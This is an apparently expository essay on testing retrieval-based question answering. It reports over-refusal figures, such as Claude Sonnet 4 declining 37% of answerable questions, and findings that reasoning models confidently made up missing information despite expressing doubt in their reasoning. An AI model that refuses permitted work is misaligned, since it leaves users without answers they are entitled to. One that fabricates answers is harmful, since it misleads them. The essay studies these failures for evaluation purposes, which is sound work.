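In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to SQuAD paragraphs. The sentence resembled the question but concerned something else, so the right answer stayed the same. For the question about leakage in 2025, the added sentence might be "Leakage at Northfield Water was 22% in 2024." Models that relied on matching words often chose the planted answer, and their scores fell sharply.

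Every question in that test still had an answer, so declining to answer was never correct. SQuAD 2.0 changed this in 2018 by adding more than 50,000 unanswerable questions. Crowdworkers wrote each one to fit the paragraph's topic and checked that the paragraph contained something that looked like an answer. If a paragraph gave a company's leakage for 2025 and its target of 10% for 2030, a worker might ask for its leakage target for 2028. Rejecting this question requires checking the year, which is harder than rejecting a question about an unrelated subject.

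These questions are labeled unanswerable because their own paragraph doesn't contain the answer. Another Wikipedia article may well contain it, so testers can't reuse the labels for a system that searches the whole collection.

### Four ways to make a question unanswerable

A tester can write an unanswerable question by inventing an entity, such as by asking when the Harrowby depot opened when no such depot exists. This guarantees that the documents lack the answer, but the unfamiliar name may make its absence easy to notice. The question is also partly a false-premise question because it assumes that the depot exists.

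**Supplying irrelevant passages.** In TRIAD, their question generator, Brehme and Jatowt imitate a failed search by pairing an answerable question with distractors only.

**Removing the supporting document.** *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) splits documents into single facts and has a language model write a question and answer from each. Filters discard questions that are too similar, so that no remaining question should be answerable from another question's fact. The program then asks each question with only its own fact removed. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) deletes only the sentence or words containing the answer, which leaves a passage that still matches the question closely.

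**Using newer outside sources.** Liu and colleagues built CRUMQs, their set of 3,048 questions, around two existing document collections:

1. A language model lists the topics that each collection covers.
2. A program gathers recent articles on each topic from sources such as Google News and PubMed.
3. A model writes questions from groups of two to six passages, at least one of which comes from an outside article. If the other passages come from the collection, the question is only partly unanswerable.
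4. The program searches the original collection with each question, and a model checks that the top ten passages do not answer it.
5. Further checks remove questions with the wrong number of hops, unclear answers or unnecessary passages.

Asking a model to write unanswerable questions without such controls works poorly. Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues tried this for a generated companion to *MTRAG*, their test of conversations about documents, and found that the questions often had at least a partial answer.

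### Why absence is hard to prove

A tester needs only one passage to show that a collection answers a question, but showing that it doesn't requires ruling out every passage, including those that word the fact differently or imply it when read together.

Searching the collection for answers to supposedly unanswerable questions catches mislabelled ones only if the search finds the evidence. Suppose the collection does answer ten out of 100 such questions. If the search finds the evidence for eight of the ten, the tester removes those and keeps 92 questions, two of them mislabelled. But keyword search found only 43% of the relevant documents on reworded lookups in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*. At that rate, the tester would remove about four questions, and about six of the remaining 96 would be mislabelled.

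These errors penalise the best systems. A system that searches better than the tester did may find the missing passage and answer correctly, but the scorer will mark it wrong for not abstaining. When a system cites a passage in its answer to an "unanswerable" question, testers should therefore read the answer and correct the label if the passage supports it. They should also check that each question is unanswerable by trying several searches and several wordings.

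Dates can provide stronger evidence that a question is unanswerable than a search can. A collection that ends in 2025 cannot report what happened in 2026, though it may contain an older fact that a 2026 article repeats. In a simulated company such as those in *CorporateBench*, testers can instead query the record used to generate the documents, provided the program that wrote them added no other facts.

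### Why scores range from 25% to 99%

TRIAD and CRUMQs both test unanswerable multi-hop questions, yet they give almost opposite impressions of current models:

| | TRIAD | CRUMQs |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the prompt | Five irrelevant ones, chosen by the testers | Whatever the system's own search returns |
| Missing evidence | All of it | All or part of it |
| Successful response | States that the passages lack the information | Counts as "acceptable", a measure from an earlier test called UAEval4RAG |
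| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-4o |
| Result | Over 99% for Gemini and Gemma, about 94% for GPT-5 nano | 23% to 28% |

The CRUMQs systems used larger models from the same companies, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the gap. How the questions were constructed probably matters more. When all five passages are irrelevant, the model has nothing to build an answer from. With a partly unanswerable question, it has some true, relevant facts and must detect that one is missing. In the depot question, for example, the staff notice alone makes "Eastgate" a plausible answer.

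TRIAD's test may also have been unusually easy for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, because the same model had labelled the passages irrelevant. Any passage it mistook for evidence would not have been in the test. This can't fully explain its performance, since Gemma did equally well.

The scoring differs just as much. A refusal to answer a CRUMQs question doesn't always count as an acceptable response. In some of Liu and colleagues' other set-ups, GPT-4o left about two-thirds or more of the questions unanswered, but fewer than 30% of its responses counted as acceptable. The low scores therefore don't mean the systems invented answers to three-quarters of the questions. On UAEval4RAG's own simpler questions, the three systems in the table scored between 28% and 67%.

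The systems also gave the expected answer to between 12% and 19% of the CRUMQs. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models knew some of the answers from training. TRIAD counts such an answer as a failure even if it is true, because the passages don't support it, whereas *RARE* gives credit for a correct answer from memory.

A claim that a model "handles unanswerable questions" means little without these details. Testers can find out which details matter by running several versions of one question. For a two-hop question, they can run it with both gold passages, with each one alone, and with neither, while keeping the prompt, distractors and scoring the same.

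The prompt itself can change the result greatly. Foo and colleagues asked GPT-4o 331 questions about Singapore government policies, each with its supporting fact removed. The basic prompt told the model to cite its sources and to say when it found nothing relevant. The strict one told it to rely only on the supplied text. These are the shares of questions that it declined:

| Text supplied | Basic prompt | Strict prompt |
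|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Not tested |
| All the remaining facts | 27% | 49% |
| The five most similar facts | 40% | 61% |

Even in the best case, GPT-4o answered 39% of the questions, and two-thirds of those answers were mostly wrong, so about a quarter of all the questions received a mostly wrong answer. GPT-4o is an old model, but its refusal rate ranged from 2% to 61% depending on the prompt, so reports of refusal rates need to include the prompt.

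### Sufficient context

Testers can also sort questions after the search by whether the passages it returned are enough to answer them. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. This label requires no reference answer, so a company can apply it to live queries. The passages don't have to be true either, so a report with a misprinted leakage figure would still be sufficient. Passages are insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

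In one of their examples, the question is what country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of whether the context was sufficient on 93% of 115 test items. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the passages matched the labels on 81%. On MuSiQue, Gemini judged the context insufficient for 55% of a sample of questions, although these came from the dataset's answerable version. Either many MuSiQue questions have gaps in their evidence or Gemini was too strict. The 115 test items came from other datasets, so Gemini's agreement with the human labels on them doesn't show which explanation is right.

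Models given insufficient context often answered wrongly instead of abstaining, but they were still correct between 35% and 62% of the time. Some of these correct answers were probably yes/no guesses, and in others the model filled a gap from memory. A program that blocked every answer when the context was insufficient would block many correct ones. Blocking them is right if answers must come only from the documents. Where memory is allowed, Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence.

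Joren and colleagues also report that retrieval makes models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Part of that drop is desirable, since the passages supplied answers to some questions. The wrong answers that models gave when the context was insufficient are better evidence of a problem.

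These are 2024 models, but Do and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. As they retrieved more documents per question, the models declined less often, so both correct and incorrect answers became more common.

### False premises in IRB1K

Do and colleagues generated IRB1K, a set of 1,000 questions, from Wikipedia sentences and the web pages they cite. A program created the 200 false-premise questions by turning each sentence into a small graph of facts, hiding the answer and changing another detail, such as a surname, date, country or quantity. One asks which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of *Sinoeocrinus lui*. In the prompt, the researchers encouraged models to reply "I don't know" or "False premise question" where appropriate.

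| Model | Ordinary single-hop, with documents | False premise, with documents | False premise, without documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 50.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.0% | 35% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.5% | 22.8% | 39.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73.5% | 20.5% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 2.8% | 1% |

GPT-4.1 was almost as good as GPT-5 on ordinary lookups but almost never identified a false premise. Lookups alone would have shown no important difference between the two models.

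The last column is misleading on its own. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout appear best at spotting false premises without documents, but Do and colleagues found that both tended to label any question as having a false premise. A test of false premises therefore needs matching questions with true premises. The water company could ask by how many points leakage fell in 2025, and in a separate question by how many points it rose. A model that rejects both premises earns no credit for rejecting the second.

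The graders had a separate category for questions that a model did not attempt, so an "I don't know" would not have counted as correct. GPT-4.1's score of 2.8% therefore doesn't mean that it accepted the other 97% of the false premises.

Changing a detail also doesn't always create a premise that the documents contradict. A document that places a fossil in one country doesn't rule out finds in Peru, so a model could reasonably reply that the documents mention none there. Testers can avoid this by changing details that the documents settle, such as whether a figure rose or fell.

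### Distracting passages and conflicting sources

The same experiment indicates how much unhelpful passages distract a model. Do and colleagues took the ordinary questions that each model could answer correctly without documents, and separated them by whether the search had found all the gold evidence. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both answered about 97% correctly when it had, but GPT-4.1 fell to 69% and GPT-5 to 88% when it had not.

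The two groups contain different questions, so difficulty may account for part of the drop. The drop counts as a fault only if the model is allowed to answer from memory.

Do and colleagues write that models handle false premises best when they know the answer and the search fails, because obviously unhelpful passages are easy to ignore. In their results, however, GPT-5 scored lower when the search failed (69%) than when it succeeded (85%). GPT-4.1 did score 100% after failed searches, but on two questions at most, because it had identified only about two of the 200 false premises without documents.

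Contradictions between documents are tested much less. Itai and colleagues included only three such questions in *LIT-RAGBench*. Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction in all three, while many other models relied on only one of the documents. Three questions are enough to show that this failure occurs, but too few to rank models.

### Do reasoning models abstain less?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. Its 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have false premises or lack context, while others are unclear or concern unknown facts, matters of opinion or recent events. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

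Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science questions, where they gave more correct answers. They often made up the missing information. Letting one reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

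The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding only correct answers during training encourages confident ones. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

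Later results do not show the same pattern. Itai and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3 235B, one of which reasons before answering. On 60 English questions that called for abstention, the reasoning version scored 92% and the other 90%. In Japanese, the scores were 90% and 87%. These differences amount to one or two questions, but the reasoning version did not score lower in either language.

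In IRB1K, reasoning models generally identified more false premises than other models. When the search missed evidence, GPT-5 answered 18% of questions wrongly and GPT-4.1 answered 31% wrongly, but these two models differ in more than reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason first, also answered only 18% wrongly because it declined more than half the questions.

The 24% drop is good evidence about the two pairs of models compared, but weak evidence about how the current generation of reasoning models behaves in a RAG system, partly because most of the questions came without a document collection. Testers should measure abstention at the reasoning setting they plan to use.

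### Refusing answerable questions

A model can score 100% on unanswerable questions by declining everything. Itai and colleagues make this visible by asking the same 54 questions with and without the relevant documents, and adding six with contradictory or incomplete evidence. These are some of the English results, with the difference between the two rates in the last column:

| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should have answered | Difference in points |
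|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87% | 2% | 85 |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 37% | 60 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best abstention score of the 15 models tested, but it also declined the most answerable questions. Subtracting the rate at which a model declines answerable questions from the rate at which it declines unanswerable ones gives zero for a model that declines everything or nothing. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 was no better than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the Japanese version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly declined only 15% of the answerable questions, so this rate can vary considerably between versions of the same test.

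The practical effect depends on how many questions the documents can answer. Suppose a company receives 1,000 questions, of which 900 are answerable, and the English rates hold:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions it answers anyway | 3 | 13 |
| Answerable questions it declines | 333 | 17 |
| Share of its refusals that are justified | 23% | 84% |

Claude Sonnet 4 would prevent ten unsupported answers but would also refuse 316 questions unnecessarily. That might be acceptable for questions about drug doses, but it would make a general help desk nearly useless.

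A single accuracy figure can hide how often a model answers unanswerable questions and how often it declines answerable ones. Katsis and colleagues labelled each turn in their conversations as answerable, partly answerable or unanswerable, and measured how often a model correctly chose between answering and saying "I don't know". Given ideal passages, GPT-4o was right 89% of the time. But judging by the dataset's counts, only about 55 turns were unanswerable. If the main comparison's 426 turns included all of these, as its selection rule suggests, a model that never declined would have scored 87%.

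Two Llama models did better than other models on those unanswerable turns, but only because they said "I don't know" too often. They scored 78% and 71% overall, well below what a model would score by never declining to answer.

The way a system prepares its documents can also cause unnecessary refusals. When Itai and colleagues split large tables into passages and shuffled them, models often declined to answer even though all the evidence was in the prompt. If a system declines many answerable questions, testers should rerun those questions with the original, unsplit documents before concluding that the model is too cautious.

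## Scoring the answers and reading the results by category

A score for a question type depends on the grading method as well as the model. Suppose the reference answer to a lookup question is "Leakage was 15% in 2025". Word overlap gives the wrong answer "Leakage was 18% in 2025" an F1 score of 80%, because four of its five words match, but gives the correct answer "15%" only 33%. If a test applies one metric to every question type, some categories can look harder just because the metric is a poor fit for their answers.

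### Metrics for each type of answer

| Answer | Suitable grading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no or "the documents do not say" | Extract the verdict and match it exactly | Ignores conditions and explanations |
| Number or date | Convert to one format, then compare values | Needs a rule for rounding |
| Name | Match a list of accepted forms, then send the rest to a judge | Judge may accept a similar name |
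| List | Precision and recall for the items | One item may have several names |
| Summary or explanation | Judge checks required facts and unsupported claims | Judge errors; cost |
| Abstention | Judge or person separates refusals from hedged answers | A refusal may precede a guess |

As the HieraRAG scores suggested, embedding similarity is a poor test of whether an answer is correct, but it can flag long answers that drift off topic.

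Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared these methods with human labels on 1,288 short answers from eight models. The average correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for word overlap and 0.85 for the best LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. They left out yes/no questions because exact match handles those well.

The figure for exact match is probably too low. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the labelled sample matched the reference exactly, but 61% did on one of the four full datasets. The sample therefore seems to contain too many answers that fail exact match.

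The judge's reliability varied with the type of answer. Its correlation with human labels was 0.90 for numbers but 0.35 for job titles, where a question often has several correct answers. For one person, the reference answer was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician". The judge accepted "hip hop artist", but the human grader did not.

The choice of metric can create a large gap between two models. On HotpotQA, Gemma 2 9B scored 56.4% and Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% under exact match, but they scored 88.7% and 84.6% under the Qwen judge. Mixtral probably wrote longer answers that contained the right name.

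It can also reverse the order of two tests. *Agentic AutoRAG* reports three metrics for the same answers:

| Dataset | Exact match | Word overlap (F1) | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.566 | 0.723 | 0.825 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 0.729 | 0.748 | 0.790 |

HotpotQA looks much harder than MultiHop-RAG by exact match but slightly easier according to the judge. MultiHop-RAG's short answers can be phrased in fewer ways, which may explain the reversal. The same reversal could happen between two categories of one test. The paper did not check its judge against human judgments, so the judge's order could be wrong too.

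In CRAG, the grading method may affect the results within a single category. Under the published version of its grading prompt, the automatic judge can accept a response to a false-premise question only if it is exactly "invalid question". Yang and colleagues used automatic grading for the simple RAG systems they built and human grading for five commercial ones, and they report that the commercial systems did much better on false-premise questions. Part of that difference may come from the grading, since a person would also accept "Taylor Swift has never released a rap album".

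### How far to trust an LLM judge

Recent language model judges agree with people on most short answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked a Qwen3 30B judge on 240 random replies to factual questions. The judge matched the human-checked labels on 97.1% of them, compared with 83.8% for a program that looked for accepted answers and refusal phrases. Replacing the judge with that program changed the outcome of two of the study's hypothesis tests.

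An agreement rate does not show whether a judge scores answers too high or too low. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a GPT-5.6 Sol judge agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of responses from four frontier models. It ranked the models in the same order as the human graders and scored them only 0.9 to 2.0 points too high. It overscored its own answers the most, though with four models this could be chance. Ho and colleagues tested whether judges favoured their own answers and found almost no sign of this, apart from a slight bias in the smallest Llama model.

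A judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, agreed with human graders at a similar rate, 88.3%, but its errors changed the score much more. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so it marked 62.1% as correct, compared with 72.0% for the human graders. Many of the rejected answers were true but less specific than the reference.

Refusals cause a different scoring error. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared the judge's labels with a person's on 100 responses to unanswerable questions, and the two agreed on 84. In ten of the 16 disagreements, the judge labeled the response an abstention and the person did not. A model that hedges and then answers anyway could therefore get credit for declining.

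Running the judge twice does not reveal these problems. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two locally run judges with nine people on 300 responses. The average correlation between the people's ratings was 0.967, so disagreement among them can't explain much of the gap between people and judges.

Testers should measure both kinds of error in each category. If a judge accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, a model with true accuracy A receives the score

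J = sA + f(1 − A), which gives A = (J − f)/(s − f).

Suppose a model is right on 80% of number questions and 80% of job-title questions. The judge accepts 98% of correct answers in both categories, but it accepts 2% of wrong numbers and 50% of wrong job titles. The model will score 79% on numbers and 88% on job titles. Hand-grading 100 answers from each category would probably reveal that the judge accepts too many wrong job titles, but correcting the scores precisely would take more, since only about 20 of each 100 would be wrong.

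### CRAG's penalty for wrong answers

Plain accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. Yang and colleagues instead give a perfect answer 1 point, an acceptable one with minor errors 0.5, a missing one 0 and an incorrect one −1. They average the points and express the result as a percentage. These are the results for two of the commercial systems, ChatGPT Plus and Meta's Meta SG, with every question weighted equally:

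| System | Perfect | Acceptable | Missing | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8% | 13.3% | 1.9% | 25.0% | 41.5 |
| Meta SG | 52.5% | 9.7% | 21.8% | 16.0% | 41.4 |

ChatGPT Plus's score is 59.8 + 0.5 × 13.3 − 25.0, or about 41.5. It gave more perfect answers than Meta SG but also far more wrong ones, and these differences cancel out almost exactly. The tie depends on the size of the penalty. ChatGPT Plus would lead by 54 to 49 if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.5 points, and Meta SG would lead by 25 to 16 if it were 2.

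The penalty also changes the verdict on retrieval. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo without documents, then with web pages and facts from a knowledge graph. Here the automatic graders counted acceptable answers as fully right:

| GPT-4 Turbo | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 20.0 |
| With documents | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 13.4 |

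Retrieval raised accuracy by 10.1 points, but wrong answers rose by 16.6 points. Yang and colleagues blame irrelevant search results for the increase in wrong answers. Llama 3 70B's score rose from 3.4 to 9.1 with the same documents, because it already gave many wrong answers without them and gave only slightly more with them.

These 2024 results are weak evidence of how much retrieval helps a current model, because newer models may remember more of the answers. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, asked three Qwen models CRAG's film questions without documents. Accuracy rose from 24% for a model with training data up to mid-2023 to 44% for a smaller one with data up to mid-2024.

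CRAG's rule needs one change for a test with unanswerable questions. Abstaining is the right response to those questions, so it should earn 1 point. If it earned 0, even a perfect model would score 0 in that category.

### When an answer is worth the risk

The size of the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect

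p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. This is greater than zero when

p > c/(1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 (CRAG) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that ordinary accuracy tests reward guessing, for the reason shown in the first row. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is the same rule solved for the penalty.

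The rule also explains why GPT-4 Turbo scored lower with retrieval. Its abstention rate fell by 26.7 percentage points, while its rate of correct answers rose by 10.1. If retrieval only turned abstentions into answers, 38% of the new answers were correct, well below the 50% needed to break even under CRAG's scoring. Retrieval would have raised the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer had been less than about 0.61 points.

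A model's abstention rate may depend on the wording of the instruction and barely change with the stated penalty. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions without documents. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

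Without the extra line, all 12 scored below zero at the 75% threshold, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. According to Moon, four frontier models in an earlier study did abstain more as the threshold rose, but also scored below zero at 75% and 90%. These tests did not involve documents, so testers should check whether their own system responds to a threshold by changing only the number in the prompt.

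Publishing the shares of correct, wrong and missing answers for each category lets readers apply their own penalty. They can't do this from a single penalised score, because many combinations of these shares produce the same score.

### Rerunning the test with gold evidence

Once the grading is sound, the next task is to find out why a category has a low score. Tang and Yang ran *MultiHop-RAG* twice, first with six passages from the best search they had tested and then with the gold evidence:

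| Model | Retrieved passages | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| PaLM | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.32 | 0.36 |

GPT-4's large gain suggests that the search caused most of its errors. Mixtral still got 64% of the questions wrong when given all the evidence, so its problem was mainly reading or reasoning, and a better search alone would not have made it reliable.

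The two columns cover different questions, however. Tang and Yang left the 301 unanswerable questions out of the second run because those have no gold evidence. If a model answered a share u of them correctly in the first run, its accuracy there on the 2,255 answerable questions was

(2,556 × overall accuracy − 301u) / 2,255.

For GPT-4, this lies between 50% and 64%, depending on u, so its gain from gold evidence was between 25 and 39 points. For Mixtral, the gain was between 0 and 13 points. Both models did well on the unanswerable questions, so their true gains were nearer the upper ends of these ranges. The diagnosis holds, but Mixtral's search problem was probably larger than the 4-point difference in the table.

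Testers can avoid this uncertainty by comparing the results question by question:

| Retrieved passages | Gold evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Missing evidence or distracting passages |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reading, reasoning, a faulty question or a grading error |
| Right | Wrong | Luck, memory or useful evidence that the test's makers did not mark |
| Right | Right | No failure in either run |

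If a question falls in the first row, the saved search results show whether the gold passages were missing. *Agentic AutoRAG* uses such records to attribute the error to the search if the gold evidence is missing and to the language model if it is present. This avoids a second run, but it attributes the error to the model even when distracting passages caused it, and it can't show whether the model would have succeeded if the search had worked.

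The rerun is most useful when two categories have the same score. Suppose the water company's assistant gets 40 of 100 chained questions and 40 of 100 synthesis questions wrong. With gold evidence, it corrects 30 of the chained answers but only 8 of the synthesis answers. A second search step would probably help with the chained questions, while the synthesis questions need a calculator or a better model.

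### Error margins for small categories

A category score is an estimate from a sample of questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy, 382 questions give a margin of 5 percentage points either way and 54 questions give 13. CRAG has 382 multi-hop questions in total, and Yang and colleagues write that most of its categories have margins below 5 points. But they tested the systems on only 1,335 of the 4,409 questions. If the question types kept their shares, the categories in the test were much smaller:

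| Category | Full dataset | Approximate number tested | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1,205 | 365 | 5 points |
| Multi-hop | 382 | 116 | 9 points |
| Post-processing-heavy | 180 | 54 | 13 points |

The margins for CRAG's penalised score are wider because each answer can move the total by up to two points instead of one. With ChatGPT Plus's mix of right and wrong answers, the margin would be about 4.5 points for the whole test and 22 for a category of 54 questions.

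The formula fails near 0% and 100%. A model that makes no errors on 54 unanswerable questions would have a margin of zero, although its true error rate could be 5%. When there are no errors, the upper limit is about 3/n, which gives 5.6% here.

The estimate is even less certain when questions are related. If a program garbles one table in the water company's report, the answers to every question about that table may be wrong. Ten paraphrases of one question provide much less evidence than ten separate questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that accounting for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error, the quantity that the formula multiplies by 1.96. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by repeatedly drawing random samples of questions, each with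 all its paraphrases, and measuring how much the score varies. Testers can sample whole documents in the same way.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models' separate margins can overlap even when one is clearly better. If both answered the same questions, testers should look at the questions where only one was right. Suppose that out of n questions, only model A is right on a and only model B is right on b. The difference in accuracy is (a − b)/n, with a margin of about

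1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n.

Suppose A scores 70% and B scores 64% on 200 questions. Treating the results as two unrelated samples gives a difference of 6 points with a margin of 9, which could easily be chance. The paired calculation depends on how often the models disagree:

| Case | Only A right | Only B right | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models usually agree | 16 | 4 | 6 points | 4.3 points |
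| Models often disagree | 36 | 24 | 6 points | 7.5 points |

The evidence favours A in the first case and is inconclusive in the second. Published averages don't show which case applies, which is partly why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers report pairwise differences and their standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing and averaging several answers to each question together let developers detect differences several times smaller.

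Testing many categories also raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. Suppose two models are equally good in all eight categories, and a tester accepts any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If the categories are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. Comparing five equally good models in pairs across eight categories takes 80 tests, and about four of them would show a false difference.

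Holm's correction, which both Moon and *Agentic AutoRAG* apply, reduces this risk. The tester calculates a p-value for each category, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. With eight categories, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/8, or 0.00625. If it passes, the next must be at most 0.05/7, and so on until one fails. A category with a p-value of 0.02 might look convincing by itself but would fail both of those steps. The tester can make the correction less severe by naming the two or three most important categories before seeing any results. If another category then shows a surprising difference, the tester can check it with new questions.

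### Category names do not rank difficulty

It is tempting to read a list of categories as a ladder from easy to hard. Lin and colleagues' benchmark, HybridRAG-Bench, shows why this can mislead. They generated 2,869 questions about recent research papers in three fields, drawing on both the text and a knowledge graph. These are Qwen 2.5 72B's scores with ordinary text search:

| Question type | AI | Governance | Bioinformatics |
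|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 53.6% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Single-hop with a condition | 67.6% | 68.4% | 68.9% |
| Multi-hop | 41.8% | 35.2% | 34.7% |
| Difficult multi-hop | 29.3% | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| Open-ended | 85.1% | 72.3% | 79.2% |

Questions with an added condition, such as a year, scored higher than lookups without one in all three fields, even though giving the model one more thing to check should make a question harder. The gap across the fields is 16 points, with a margin of about 6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model did about equally well on the two types without documents, so memory doesn't explain the gap. The condition probably gave the search more words to match, as it seems to have done in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*.

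The ranking of question types by score depends on the system. Think-on-Graph, a method that follows links in the knowledge graph, scored 53.1% on plain single-hop questions about AI and 35.1% on conditional ones. Lin and colleagues took the conditions from the text, so a method that relies on the graph may not have access to them.

The open-ended questions, which require combining several pieces of evidence, scored highest in this table. A judge may accept a broadly correct explanation more readily than a name that has to match, so these scores do not establish that synthesis was easier than lookup.

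The benchmark's counterfactual questions ask how a result would change if, say, a study had used a different method. On these questions about the governance papers, the model scored 92% when it reasoned step by step without documents and 23% with text search. Adding only neighbouring facts from the graph lowered the score to 2%, and the researchers found that this often led to replies such as "I don't know". A low score here partly reflects how often the model declines to speculate, which many companies would want from a system that answers from documents.

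Hop count alone is also a weak guide to difficulty. When Lee and colleagues tested models on health news for *GRADE*, average accuracy fell only from 58% on two-hop questions to 49% on five-hop questions. But when they grouped questions by both hop count and retrieval difficulty, o1-mini's error rate rose from 22% in the easiest group to 64% in the hardest.

Within the grid, errors did not always increase with each extra hop or each step up in retrieval difficulty. Lee and colleagues attribute the exceptions to complex interactions between search and reasoning. Chance could also explain them, because each hop count had only about 200 questions, or roughly 50 per cell. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error for one cell is 14 points. Their correlations above 0.9 between difficulty and error are also weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from just four cells along the grid's diagonal,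 where hops and retrieval difficulty increase together.

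## Using category scores to choose a model for deployment

Category scores show where each system is strong, but a company usually has to pick one system for all its questions. It must therefore decide how much weight to give each category, and the weights can change which system ranks first.

### Question mix in CRAG

Yang and colleagues tested five commercial systems on *CRAG* and scored them in two ways. The first score counts every question equally. The second weights each question type by how often real users ask it. Both deduct a point for a wrong answer.

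| System | All questions equal | Weighted by traffic | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 50.6 | 60.5 | 11.6 seconds |
| Gemini Advanced | 49.3 | 59.3 | 5.2 seconds |
| ChatGPT Plus | 41.5 | 41.8 | 6.2 seconds |
| Meta SG | 41.4 | 50.5 | 3.4 seconds |
| Perplexity | 34.9 | 45.9 | 4.6 seconds |

ChatGPT Plus dropped from third place to last. The weighting raised its share of perfect answers by only 2 points, compared with 6 to 9 points for the others. Its share of wrong answers rose slightly, while theirs fell. It was probably weaker than the others on the question types people ask most.

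Question type may not explain the whole change, because the second score also weights five subject areas equally. Finance and films make up 49% of *CRAG*'s questions but only 40% of the weighted score. A system that did badly on share prices would score higher with this weighting even if the mix of question types stayed the same.

Chance also affects the scores. The margin of error for one system's score on the whole test is about 4.5 points, and weighting the categories unequally usually widens it. Meta SG's lead of 8.7 points over ChatGPT Plus is fairly convincing, but Perplexity's lead of 4.1 points is not.

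Copilot Pro came first by either method. Many companies would reasonably have preferred Gemini Advanced, which was only about a point behind and answered in less than half the time.

### Question mix and the cost of errors

Suppose the water company is choosing between two systems with these scores:

| | Lookup | Multi-hop | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| System B | 88% | 75% | 85% |

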